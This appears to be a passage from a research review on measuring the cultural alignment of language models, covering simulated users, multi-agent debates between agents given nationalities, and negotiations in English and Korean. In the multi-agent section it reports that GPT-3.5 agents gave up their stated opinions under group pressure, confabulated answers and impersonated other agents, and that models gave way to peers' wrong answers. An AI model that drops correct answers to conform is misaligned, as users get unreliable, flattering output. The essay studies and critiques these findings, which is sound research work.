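where μ is the mean of a country's three choices on the five-point scale and σ is their standard deviation, with the ends of the range rounded to whole numbers. If all three people choose reply 2, only that reply is correct, and a random guess succeeds 20 percent of the time. If they choose 2, 2 and 3, two replies are correct. If they choose 1, 2 and 3, three are correct, and guessing succeeds 60 percent of the time. A country whose participants disagree more is therefore easier for every model, and India's low score may partly mean that its three participants agreed. With 48 conversations, the margin of error for one model in one country is also about 14 points either way.

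### Real users on the same tasks

In *CultureConverse*, the judge rated how natural and plausible each conversation was. Those ratings can't show whether an assistant that does well with a simulated user would do well with a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In one task, the user wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but will exchange only the thermostat if the right keyboard isn't available. The agent succeeds if it makes the correct changes in the shop's database and gives the user all the information requested.

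The agent was always GPT-4o. The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the user, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20, for a total of 18. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of these tasks in English. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants from the other countries were aged 18 to 34.

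Seshadri and colleagues measured the error of the simulation as

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with real users at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. For all American participants together, E was 15.1 points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2 percent with real users and 50 percent with simulated ones, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, real users succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. On those with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, they managed only 39.0 percent.

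Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 30 percent will fail five times in a row 17 percent of the time, and would then count as impossible. A second set of simulated runs would probably have done better on the "impossible" tasks too. But the choice of tasks can't explain differences between groups, since all of them faced the same 18 tasks. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

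| Group | Simulation error E | Success with real users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The clearest difference is between the two American groups. Across all ages, the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whose success rate was also 11 points lower. The gap in success was largest among people over 55, at 19 points, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The differences in error are also uncertain, because with about 40 people per group, even a perfect simulation would show an error of roughly 5 points by chance.

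Simulated users were more polite than real ones, using words such as "please" or "sorry" in 39 percent of their messages, compared with 20 percent for real users. They also asked questions about twice as often. When Seshadri and colleagues instructed the simulated user to be less polite, the error fell for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but rose for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English.

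Another of their experiments bears on *CultureConverse*, which relies on personas to make its users differ. They gave the simulated user a typical name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Even the improvement for India is doubtful, because the simulated success rate there rose from 50 to 55.6 percent, further from the 46.2 percent of real Indian users, and the error fell only after the researchers had sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels. *CultureConverse* uses much richer personas, which may work better, but a nationality in the prompt doesn't guarantee a more realistic user.

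### What these errors could do to a ranking

A simulation can misjudge every assistant and still rank them correctly. Let R be an assistant's success rate with real users and e the error that the simulation adds. The simulated gap between assistants A and B is then

(R_A − R_B) + (e_A − e_B).

If the error e is the same for assistants A and B, it cancels when they are compared. But suppose A succeeds with 50 percent of real users and B with 46 percent. If the simulation adds 5 points to A's score and 10 to B's, B appears to win by 56 to 55. GPT-4o was the only agent in the study, so the study did not measure how much e varies between assistants.

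Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62 percent of the failures with real people to the user alone, but only 40 percent of those with simulated users. An assistant that is good at catching misunderstandings will therefore probably have fewer chances to show it in a simulation, while one that carries out clear instructions accurately will probably look better than it should.

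Differences between groups can also change which assistant is best. Suppose assistant A succeeds with 54 percent of one group and 36 percent of another, while B succeeds with 50 and 44 percent. If q is the second group's share of users, A's overall success rate is 54 − 18q percent and B's is 50 − 6q percent, so B is better whenever the second group makes up more than a third of users. If the simulated users all behaved like the first group, A would score higher whatever the second group's actual share.

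Rankings from different simulations are even harder to compare. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on all 115 shopping tasks was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. *CultureConverse* avoids this problem by using GPT-5 mini as the user for every assistant, but that choice could favour particular models throughout the ranking. The top three assistants are all from OpenAI, as is GPT-5 mini.

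Eleven of the 18 models have averages between 3.61 and 3.82. The published margins of error, about 0.01 either way, cover only chance variation between conversations, not errors in the simulated user, so even the many differences that exceed these margins may not be reliable. A difference in e of a tenth of a point would reorder much of this group. The full-point gap between GPT-5 mini and Mistral Small is more likely to be reliable. Repeating the test with a different model as the user would show which rankings depend on having GPT-5 mini in that role. To find out whether the order holds for people, researchers would need to have members of several subgroups take the same problems to at least two of the assistants.

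## Open discussion among agents given different nationalities

In *CultureConverse*, the simulated user has a problem and the assistant tries to solve it. Other researchers have let agents of different nationalities discuss a question, with no hidden norm to discover or deal to negotiate. They study what the discussion produces, and have reported training examples, changes of opinion, and better answers than one model gives alone. It is often hard to tell how much the nationalities contributed to these results.

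### CulturePark and its training examples

An early system of this kind, *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), produced training data. In every conversation, GPT-3.5 played both Lily, an English-speaking agent, and a man or woman from one of eight cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish or Turkish. Each conversation began with a question from the World Values Survey or the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. In one, an agent named Abdul strongly agrees that making his parents proud is one of his main goals in life. Lily replies that she respects his view but puts personal fulfilment first.

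GPT-4 then extracted the opinions Lily's partner had expressed, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. They obtained ten training samples for each of 4,100 survey items, or 41,000 in total. A typical sample pairs the question about parents with the answer "Strongly agree" and a reason, such as that pleasing one's elders shows respect. Li and colleagues used the samples to train a separate version of GPT-3.5 for each culture.

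They tested these models mainly on content moderation tasks, such as detecting hate speech, insults and spam. The trained models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures and came close in the other three. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, and reported the results of this ablation for four cultures. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.488 for GPT-3.5 without this training. It rose to 0.576 after training on opinions taken directly from the dialogues, to 0.601 when they also checked the opinions against the survey, and to 0.613 when they removed duplicates as well. Training on the unfiltered opinions thus accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement. The Portuguese score hardly improved, from 0.593 to 0.603.

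Every version in that ablation used dialogues, so it can't show whether having two agents talk helped. In an experiment that comes closer to testing this, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 a survey question and its answer, asked for ten supporting reasons, and trained models on those lists instead. With 50 survey questions and tests in Chinese, Korean and Turkish, models trained on dialogues did better than models trained on either set of lists. The comparison is useful because both methods started from the same survey answers. But GPT-4 had extracted and filtered the opinions from the dialogues, and Li and colleagues don't mention doing the same to the lists, so the filtering may explain part of the difference.

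It is also unclear how much content moderation has to do with culture. Spam is unwanted everywhere, and one of the five Korean test sets comes from English-language Reddit posts.

In a third test, 24 people aged 22 to 25 each learned about one culture by talking to a model. Twelve talked to a trained model and twelve to GPT-4, so each culture had two learners per model. They then took an exam based on a values questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, answering as they thought members of the culture would. The score was the distance

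D = √Σ(a − h)²,

where a is the learner's result on each of six cultural dimensions and h is Hofstede's figure for the culture. The average distance was 175.75 after talking to the trained models and 215.59 after talking to GPT-4. Satisfaction averaged 4.33 and 3 out of 5.

The trained models did better in all six cultures. If the two kinds of model taught equally well, one kind would do better in all six about 3 percent of the time, so the result is probably not luck, though two learners per cell are too few to show much about the size of the effect. Several participants complained that GPT-4 gave vague, noncommittal answers. The outline for their conversations covered the exam's topics, including whether it is bad to have two bosses, and a model that answers such questions bluntly prepares learners for the exam better than one that hedges.

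### Why the dialogues say little about cultural knowledge

The prompt for Abdul, the agent representing Arabic culture, includes the survey answer on making one's parents proud and instructs him to conform to it in everything he says, so he does not have to know it already. Li and colleagues call this self-calibration. On the statement that children suffer when their mother works for pay, the survey answer for Arabic culture was strong agreement. When Li and colleagues left this answer out of the prompt, Abdul contradicted it.

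The later filtering also pushed the opinions towards the survey answers. GPT-4 compared each extracted opinion with the survey answer, rewrote those that contradicted it, and discarded any that still didn't fit or were irrelevant. The researchers therefore ensured that the final samples agreed with the survey. GPT-3.5 added the reasons, but nobody compared these with the reasons real respondents would give. The samples may still be good training material, as the moderation results suggest, but they aren't evidence that GPT-3.5 could represent the eight cultures accurately on its own.

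Li and colleagues also report that 80.8 percent of statements in a sample of the dialogues expressed cross-cultural understanding. GPT-4 Turbo judged this by answering yes or no to a one-line question. Lily tends to begin her replies by saying that she understands and respects Abdul's perspective. Chatbots readily produce sentences like that, and one would probably get a "yes" whatever followed it.

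### Five nationalities and two private answers

Abdul's prompt fixed his opinion, so the conversation could not change it. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) let agents change their opinions and counted how often they did. These agents also ran on GPT-3.5, and they discussed survey questions about international relations in groups of five with different nationalities.

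Each agent first answers the question privately. The researchers exclude any agent whose answer does not fit its country's survey results, so here too the opening opinions match the survey by selection. The remaining agents then discuss the question, under instructions either to defend their own position (debate) or to work together (collaboration). A chat manager decides who speaks and summarises the group's answer. Finally, each agent answers privately again.

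One question was whether Ukraine should join the European Union within ten years. The Bulgarian agent argued in favour, citing stability, trade and security. The Italian agent objected that Ukraine's economy is weak and that member states are tired of enlargement.

The researchers classified groups by their initial disagreement, using Shannon entropy:

S = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the group that holds each opinion. A unanimous group has S = 0. A group with one dissenter has S = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72, and a group with five different opinions has S = 2.32. The table shows how many agents gave a different private answer after the discussion.

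| Agent's position before the discussion | Changed after debate | Changed after collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| In a unanimous group | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| In a majority of four against one | 31.3% | 27.9% |
| In a minority of two against three | 43.5% | 42.5% |
| Alone against four who agree | 46.0% | 51.3% |
| In a group with five different opinions | 74.4% | 71.5% |

After a debate, lone dissenters changed their answer 46 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for members of unanimous groups. Of the dissenters who changed, 88 percent adopted the group's answer. Baltaji and colleagues compare this with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. In Asch's work, having a single ally greatly reduced the pressure to conform, but GPT-3.5 agents in a minority of two changed their answer almost as often as those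 who stood alone.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with pressure from a majority, which should be strongest when the other four agents agree with one another. An agent whose view nobody shared changed its answer 46 percent of the time in that situation and 74 percent of the time when all five disagreed. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that each opinion in the transcript influences the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears, because the other speakers are only part of the text that the model continues.

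A simpler explanation may be that the questions differed. Five agents can hold five different opinions only if the question has at least five options, and the question about Ukraine had two. A model that is unsure and answers twice will change its answer more often when it has more options, even without discussion. Groups are also more likely to be unanimous on questions where the model has a firm answer. The difference between 46 and 15 percent therefore combines the effect of the discussion with differences between the questions.

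Asking the same agents twice with no discussion in between would separate the effect of discussion from change that would have happened anyway. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) includes this control. It gives agents personas with an assigned stance on an issue and uses six fixed questionnaire items to measure how far they move from that stance. Subtracting the change without discussion from the total change gives the part due to the group. If 30 percent of Baltaji and colleagues' lone dissenters would have switched anyway, for instance, the group would account for only 16 of the 46 percentage points. The 2026 study compared six models under matched conditions and found that drift under discussion varied by model, so the percentages for GPT-3.5 should not be applied to other models.

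Newer models still give way to a group. Soffer and colleagues' experiment with wrong answers from peers showed this for questions with one correct answer, where giving way is plainly a mistake. It is less clear what an agent should do when discussing opinions, since a real Italian might be persuaded by a Bulgarian's good argument. GPT-3.5's behaviour is objectionable because it changed its opinion so often, and because the changes had so little to do with which agents held which view.

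### Conformity, confabulation and impersonation

Baltaji and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inconstancy. In their strict sense, an agent conforms when it voices its teammates' opinion during the discussion but privately holds a different one both before and after. The percentages in the table above instead measure lasting changes of answer, which the researchers call peer influence.

It is unclear how often strict conformity occurred. Baltaji and colleagues write that lone dissenters who kept their private answer had voiced a different one in about half of cases. But their results table gives 73 percent for debates and 84 percent for unanimous groups, even though the latter had no other opinion to conform to. The column may be mislabelled and show how often the public and private answers agreed.

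Signs of conformity appeared even before the discussion began. The agent that spoke first often departed from its private answer, and did so more in groups with more varied opinions. It knew only the other agents' nationalities, so it may have guessed their views and adjusted to them, but the number of answer options could also explain this pattern. The first speaker's answer mattered a good deal because groups tended to settle on it.

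Confabulation is giving a final answer that appeared neither in the agent's first private answer nor in the discussion. Impersonation is adopting another nationality, as when the Spanish agent in the debate on Ukraine begins a message with "As the French agent". The researchers searched for phrases of this form, so they would have missed an agent that adopted another country's point of view without saying so.

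Baltaji and colleagues write in their abstract that instructing agents to defend their opinions made inconstancy more common, but the results in the same paper mostly show the opposite. This is probably because the study exists in two versions with different numbers. The abstract and results agree in the other version, which appeared in the proceedings of an August 2024 workshop as *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024).

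| Measure | Version | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated final answers | *Persona Inconstancy* | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Confabulated final answers | Workshop | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Messages with impersonation | *Persona Inconstancy* | 0.02% or 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Messages with impersonation | Workshop | 3.1% | 0.3% |

The two figures in the third row come from different passages of the same paper. In *Persona Inconstancy*, debate also led fewer lone dissenters to change their answer than collaboration did, but it led slightly more members of unanimous groups to change theirs. The two versions describe the same procedure with the same model, yet their rates of confabulation in debates differ by a factor of 14, so these results do not support a firm conclusion about debate and collaboration. In both versions, lone dissenters changed their answer more often than members of unanimous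 groups did. In the workshop paper's debates, 53 percent of lone dissenters and 29 percent of members of unanimous groups changed.

### Two models discussing one story

Later researchers have mostly used discussion to improve answers. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models discuss the etiquette stories from *NormAd*. They paired different models instead of assigning nationalities, hoping that models with different training data would know different things. They chose from seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3, the Korean–English EXAONE 3 and the multilingual Aya 23.

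Both models read the story, the country and the relevant rule, and each decides whether the behaviour was acceptable. They comment on each other's decisions, then decide again. If they still disagree, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the exchange and makes the final decision. In a variant, each agent can choose to reflect on its own answer instead of commenting on the other's.

The seven small models averaged 48.6 percent accuracy when they answered alone without the rule and 66.9 percent with it. The average rose to 68.9 percent when each model reviewed its own answer once. Debate followed by adjudication was more accurate than either model alone in 20 of the 21 pairs, and more accurate than self-review in 20 of the 21 as well. For example, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 9B scored 63.7 and 68.9 percent separately and 79.7 percent together.

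Since every prompt included the rule, these scores mostly reflect how well the models applied it. Including the rule also raised scores more than the discussion between agents did.

The adjudicator complicates the comparison further. Gemma 2 27B scored 79.2 percent with no debate at all, and only two of the 21 pairs matched that. Someone who can run the larger model gains almost nothing by adding two smaller ones. It might even have produced most of the improvement by itself. Suppose that two models are each right 67 percent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that wrong answers split evenly between the two remaining options. Without any discussion, they agree on the right answer in 0.67² = 45 percent of cases, agree on a wrong one in 0.33²/2 = 5 percent, and disagree in the other 50. If the larger model then picks the right answer in 60 percent of the disagreements, the overall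 accuracy is

0.45 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.75,

which is close to what many of the pairs achieved with a discussion.

Ki and colleagues have a good reply to this, because they also scored each agent's final decision before adjudication. Those decisions were on average 7 percent more accurate than the same models' answers alone. Yi 1.5 rose from 70.7 to 76.6 percent after debating with Llama 3, while the pair's adjudicated answer was lower, at 74.7 percent. So the exchange of comments helped, but both agents in a pair did better than with self-review in only 9 of 21 cases.

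Ki and colleagues calculated how often at least one model in a pair was right without debate, as evidence that the models complement one another. For Llama 3 and EXAONE 3 this was 87.5 percent, although each was right only about 64 percent of the time. Independent errors would produce nearly the same figure (1 − 0.36² = 87 percent). The two models clearly fail on different stories, but careless mistakes could cause this even if the models didn't know about different cultures.

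### Five personas in search of common ground

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (January 2026) returned to personas in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*. They wanted answers that do not silently assume one culture. For example, a model asked a general question about food may reply with roast chicken, or with hotpot if the question is in Chinese.

The method uses one underlying model with five personas, each representing a region: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each also has a list of values, such as individual rights for the Dutch planner and social harmony for the Chinese student. In the first round, the personas answer the question separately. In the second, they read one another's answers and revise their own, with instructions to look for common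 ground while keeping their differences. A final call to the model merges the five answers into one.

The researchers wrote 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese. A judge model labelled every answer as favouring a particular region or showing no bias. The averages below are for the English questions and eight judge models.

| Underlying model | Direct answer, no bias | Cultural debate, no bias |
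|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Mistral Large | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 62.0% |

The judges disagreed widely. With the debate, the share of GPT-4o's answers judged unbiased rose from 60 to 94 percent according to GPT-4o, stayed at 17 percent according to Mistral, and fell from 30 to 21 percent according to DeepSeek-R1. GLM4 judged 99 percent of answers unbiased with or without the debate. Tan and colleagues therefore prefer a vote among several judges with their own cultural personas, which raised GPT-4o's score from 69 to 86 percent. A tie between "no bias" and a region counts as no bias, so ties can only raise the score.

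An answer can get full marks in this discussion by being general, because the agents are instructed to turn culture-specific details into general principles and the judges reward answers that favour nobody. This aim differs from accommodation. The woman in Singapore with a guest from Kelantan would have little use for advice that worked equally well in Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is not always best.

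Their ablation is more informative than the main result because it removes the personas and leaves the rest in place. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the full method produced unbiased answers to 80 percent of the English questions. This fell to 59 percent without personas, 61 percent without the instruction to seek common ground, and 60 percent with a single agent. The differences are too large to be chance variation between questions, so the personas contributed something.

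They did so only when combined with the common-ground instruction and several agents. The 80 percent matches the published figure for Qwen3-8B, and the same judge rated 63 percent of that model's answers unbiased when it was asked directly. If that is the model in the ablation, those reduced versions all did worse than asking the model directly, although a version with three of the five agents scored 70 percent. Stopping after one round gave 53 percent, and adding a third round cut the score from 80 to 64. Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive smoothing of the answers. However, they did not repeat any runs, and a method that loses most of its benefit when the agents talk for one more round may not work as well on new questions.

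The comparison also lacks the obvious, simple alternative of asking one model for an answer that draws on several regions. The single-agent version in the ablation has one persona and no other agents' answers to read, so nothing led it to include other regions. Much of the debate's effect may come from adding mansaf, a Jordanian dish, and ugali, a Kenyan staple, to the answer alongside the roast chicken, which one sentence in the prompt might also do.

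### Countries, curiosity and stereotypes

*CuriousTogether* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, November 2026) has the most thorough set of controls. Three agents running on the same model worked together on eight kinds of task, including writing stories, answering common-sense questions and assigning jobs to men and women. In half of the conditions, each agent's prompt told it to assume that it came from a particular country, and the three countries were on different continents. The researchers separately varied whether all, one or none of the agents were told to be curious and ask the others questions. They tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

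Giving the agents nationalities made little difference. The only effect that stood out was on the novelty score for stories, which rose from 0.588 to 0.647 (p ≈ 0.007). The score is the distance between the vector of the new story and that of a reference story with the same title, so it increases when the writer strays from the subject. Country labels encourage this. An Australian agent asks how "the kangaroo spirit" will help the hero understand a cosmic rift, and an Argentinian one asks about the significance of a condor feather. The result also might not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which Borah and colleagues applied to the curiosity results but not to the culture results. Multiplying 0.007 by the number of tasks, eight, gives 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

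Curiosity had a larger effect, significantly improving performance on three of the eight tasks after correction: generating scientific hypotheses, a word-association game, and avoiding stereotypes. In the stereotype task, four characters divide up jobs, such as planning strategy and scheduling meetings for a legal team. The stereotype rate is the share of scenarios in which men get all the technical or leading roles and women get all the organising roles. The published figures for two models show what different parts of the method contribute.

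| Set-up | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 65.8% |
| One agent that revises its own answer | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| Three agents that never talk | 49.6% | 32.4% |
| Three agents in conversation, none curious | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Three agents in conversation, with curiosity | 33.1% | 27.2% |

For both models, three agents that talked without asking questions produced more stereotyped assignments than three that never talked, and for Llama 3 they did worse than a single agent. Qwen2.5 achieved most of its improvement without any conversation, and the remaining 5 points or so could be chance, since there were only 111 scenarios.

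The curious agents did best, but their prompts differed from the others in more than the instruction to ask questions. Borah and colleagues ran a control that gave both groups the same instructions to be fair, stay open to revision and seek a well-justified consensus, but required only one group to ask a question. The advantage of asking fell from 5.1 points in the main experiment to 1.1 for DeepSeek 7B, and from 11.3 to 6.0 for Mistral 7B. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to have come from telling the agents to be fair, though the sample was small, at 60 examples per task.

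On this task, the stereotype rate averaged 24.4 percent with country labels and 25.6 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error. The labels did change what the agents talked about. Brazilian agents mentioned their background in 57.9 percent of cases, and one, discussing who should make the coffee, brought up its "Brazilian background with coffee culture". Borah and colleagues use the labels only to vary the agents' reasoning and say that they do not represent real cultures faithfully. The coffee example illustrates why, because the agent argued against one stereotype by acting out another.

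The paper's claim that culture helps with moral judgments has even weaker support. Each moral question has two possible answers, and average accuracy was around 50 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The figures for this task are also inconsistent, showing curiosity as slightly harmful in one place and slightly helpful in another.

### Personas, different models or extra computation

A discussion among agents can produce a better answer than asking a model directly for at least three reasons. The personas may bring in cultural knowledge or considerations that the model would otherwise leave out. The agents may run on different models that make different mistakes. Or the system may do better because it uses more computation, since five agents in two rounds plus a summary need eleven model calls, while a direct answer needs one.

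Extra computation is the first thing to rule out, because it can produce sizeable gains with no culture in sight. If a model is right with probability p and answers three times independently, at least two of the answers are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.65 this is 0.72, so a majority vote adds 7 points even though the three copies have identical prompts and never communicate. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A fair baseline for a discussion is therefore a single model given the same amount of compute, or a vote among agents that don't talk. Borah and colleagues used both, and their results for Qwen2.5 show how much of the apparent benefit of discussion these baselines can account for. Ki and colleagues' self-review is a weaker version of the single-model baseline, because one model reviewing its own answer uses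 fewer calls than two models and an adjudicator.

However, extra computation alone can't explain why Tan and colleagues' method did well. They also ran an ordinary multi-agent debate without cultural personas, and it lowered GPT-4o's average on the English questions from 47.6 to 39.5 percent. The method's gains could have come from the personas or from the instructions to look for common ground, so the version without personas is an important comparison.

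The two studies that removed the personas while keeping the agents, rounds and instructions found different effects. Tan and colleagues' result fell by 21 points, whereas Borah and colleagues' barely changed. The tasks probably explain this. Tan and colleagues' judges reward answers that cover several regions, and personas from several regions are a direct way to get such answers. Borah and colleagues used common-sense questions and job assignments, which have no such connection to the agents' countries. Their personas were also much less detailed, with a single sentence each, compared with Tan and colleagues' paragraph of biography and list of values.

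Neither result shows that the personas added knowledge. Each of the two studies runs all its agents on one model, so the model could have given the same facts about ugali without the Nairobi health worker persona. A persona can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can change which facts the model brings up. That may be valuable, because models often fail to use facts they have learned.

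Pairing different models can help in principle. The control is a pair of identical models that debate under the same rules as a mixed pair. All 21 of Ki and colleagues' pairs were mixed, so their main results show that two models do better than one, but not that using different models helps.

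## Negotiations in which language or cultural values are varied

Tan and colleagues' judges disagreed widely about which answers were biased, because a discussion about food or jobs has no result that a program can record. A program can record the result of a sale, since the two sides either agree on a price or don't, and every offer is a number. Researchers can therefore change one thing, such as the language, and measure the effect.

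### Scoring without a judge

In one of the bargaining games in *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025), two agents divide a book, two hats and two balls. Agent A privately values each ball at 4 points, each hat at 1 and the book at 0. Agent B values the book at 6 and every other item at 1. After discussion, each secretly submits a list of what it wants. If the lists are compatible, a script adds up each agent's points. If they clash, both agents get zero. In the published example, A takes the balls and a hat for 9 points, and B takes the book and the other hat for 7.

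Measures based on actions can also describe how the agents bargained. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) shows from opening offers alone that every model playing a buyer started at $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept, which human buyers did not do. These measures are more reliable than a judge's opinion, but they can't show whether an agent's behaviour was appropriate in a particular culture.

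### Twelve sales in English and Korean

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) tested whether an instruction to be headstrong has the same effect in two languages. It used 12 listings from CraigslistBargain, a collection of negotiations over American classified ads. There were two listings each for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics, and each listing had an asking price and a private target price for each side.

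Gemini 3.6 Flash played both buyer and seller. The seller opened at the asking price, and the two then alternated for up to 16 turns. Each turn consisted of a message, an action (offer, counter-offer, accept or reject) and, where relevant, a price. Accepting or rejecting ended the negotiation.

The researchers varied the language, the seller's need for cash and the buyer's persona. They told cooperative buyers to concede readily and headstrong buyers to hold to their target and concede slowly. Neutral buyers had no such instruction. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations three times per listing, for a total of 432 negotiations, of which 430 were usable. The price columns in the table show where the average deal fell between the buyer's target (0) and the seller's target (1).

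| Buyer | Seller needs cash quickly | Deals, English | Deals, Korean | Price, English | Price, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | No | 100.0% | 97.2% | 0.939 | 0.704 |
| Cooperative | Yes | 97.2% | 100.0% | 0.751 | 0.428 |
| Neutral | No | 11.1% | 50.0% | 0.270 | 0.251 |
| Neutral | Yes | 38.9% | 97.2% | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Headstrong | No | 13.9% | 27.8% | 0.705 | 0.122 |
| Headstrong | Yes | 54.2% | 91.7% | 0.320 | 0.034 |

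Overall, 52.5 percent of the English negotiations and 77.3 percent of the Korean ones ended in a deal. The increase came from neutral buyers, whose deal rate rose from 25.0 to 73.6 percent, and headstrong buyers, whose rate rose from 34.0 to 59.7 percent.

Surprisingly, headstrong buyers closed more deals than neutral ones in English. This may be because the headstrong buyers' prompt included an instruction to give way if they would otherwise lose the deal, which the neutral buyers' prompt lacked. When the seller was in no hurry, 32 of the 36 English negotiations with a neutral buyer broke down, and in 28 of those the buyer walked away after treating its target as a hard limit. In Korean, the order was reversed, with neutral buyers closing more deals than headstrong ones.

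### Prices and concessions

The listings range from phones to housing, so Eom and Khandwekar put all prices on one scale:

z(p) = (p − b) / (s − b),

where p is the agreed price, b is the buyer's target and s is the seller's. Suppose a buyer hopes to pay $120 for a bicycle and the seller hopes to get $200. A deal at $160 has z = 40/80 = 0.5. The average was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean, which for this bicycle would mean about $161 and $141.

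These averages include only negotiations that ended in a deal, and the language affects which ones do. They also give each of the six conditions equal weight, although one English condition produced only four deals. Eom and Khandwekar therefore caution against concluding that buyers get better prices in Korean. This is much less of a problem for the cooperative buyers, who reached a deal in 71 of 72 negotiations in each language. Their average price fell from 0.845 in English to 0.566 in Korean, or from $188 to $165 for the bicycle. So the language affected the prices cooperative buyers got, even though their agreement rate was too high to show an effect.

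The offers reveal who gave way. Buyers opened at almost the same point in both languages, only 0.024 higher in Korean. Over the negotiation, Korean-speaking buyers then conceded 0.086 less than English-speaking ones, while sellers conceded 0.349 more. Together these changes should narrow the final gap by

0.024 − 0.086 + 0.349 = 0.287,

and the measured figure was 0.286. The sellers thus account for the whole of the narrowing. On the bicycle, they would have come down by an extra $28.

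Eom and Khandwekar say in their abstract that politeness reveals the reason. A judge model labelled 11.7 percent of sellers' rejections, counter-offers and other face-threatening messages as softened in Korean, compared with 3.6 percent in English. In the main text, they say more cautiously that these labels do not establish a mechanism. The cautious reading is better because sellers were still blunt in nearly nine out of ten of these messages in Korean, and nobody formally checked the labels against human judgments.

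### How much the Korean result supports

Repeated runs of one sale are not independent evidence, so Eom and Khandwekar base their statistical tests on the 12 listings. Korean had the higher agreement rate in 11 of them and tied in the other. If language made no difference, the chance of all 11 differences pointing the same way would be

2 × (1/2)¹¹ = 1/1024.

The published p-value of 0.0039 is the uncorrected p-value multiplied by four, because the researchers had planned four tests. For this model and these prompts, the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is much less certain because the difference ranged from 0 to 61 percentage points across listings.

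A repeat with Qwen3.7 Flash in both roles gave weaker support. Agreement rose from 34.7 percent in English to 48.6 percent in Korean, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase ran from 0.0 to 28.7 points. Sellers again conceded more in Korean, though only by 0.121. Agreement rose by a similar amount for all three personas, 12 to 15 points, so the concentration of the increase among neutral and headstrong buyers seems specific to Gemini.

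The instructions may also be stronger in one language than in another. The researchers translated everything except the response format, including the personas and the line about the seller's finances. "You need the cash quickly" became a Korean sentence closer to "You urgently need cash". This line raised agreement by 22 points in English and 38 in Korean, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction. Translation can also change the tone of a listing. The translation model added friendly closing lines to four of the 12 descriptions, which the researchers removed.

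Translated personas can't explain everything, however. The agreement rate between a neutral buyer and a seller in no hurry rose from 11.1 to 50.0 percent, though neither gets such instructions in either language. The only translated text in that condition is the listing and a sentence giving the agent's role and prices, but the Korean for "target price" might still sound less like a limit than the English does.

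It is also unclear whose language mattered, because buyer and seller always spoke the same one. Sellers made the larger concessions, but they may have been responding to something in the Korean-speaking buyers' messages. Pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse, would help separate these explanations.

*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) used mixed pairs of this kind in six simple games. A model played against itself, with each side receiving the game in a different language, and the sides then swapped languages. The score was (wins − losses)/games. All three small models tested did best on average in English, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest of the eight languages. Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.22 at tic-tac-toe in German, but +0.20 when it received the game in German and reasoned in English.

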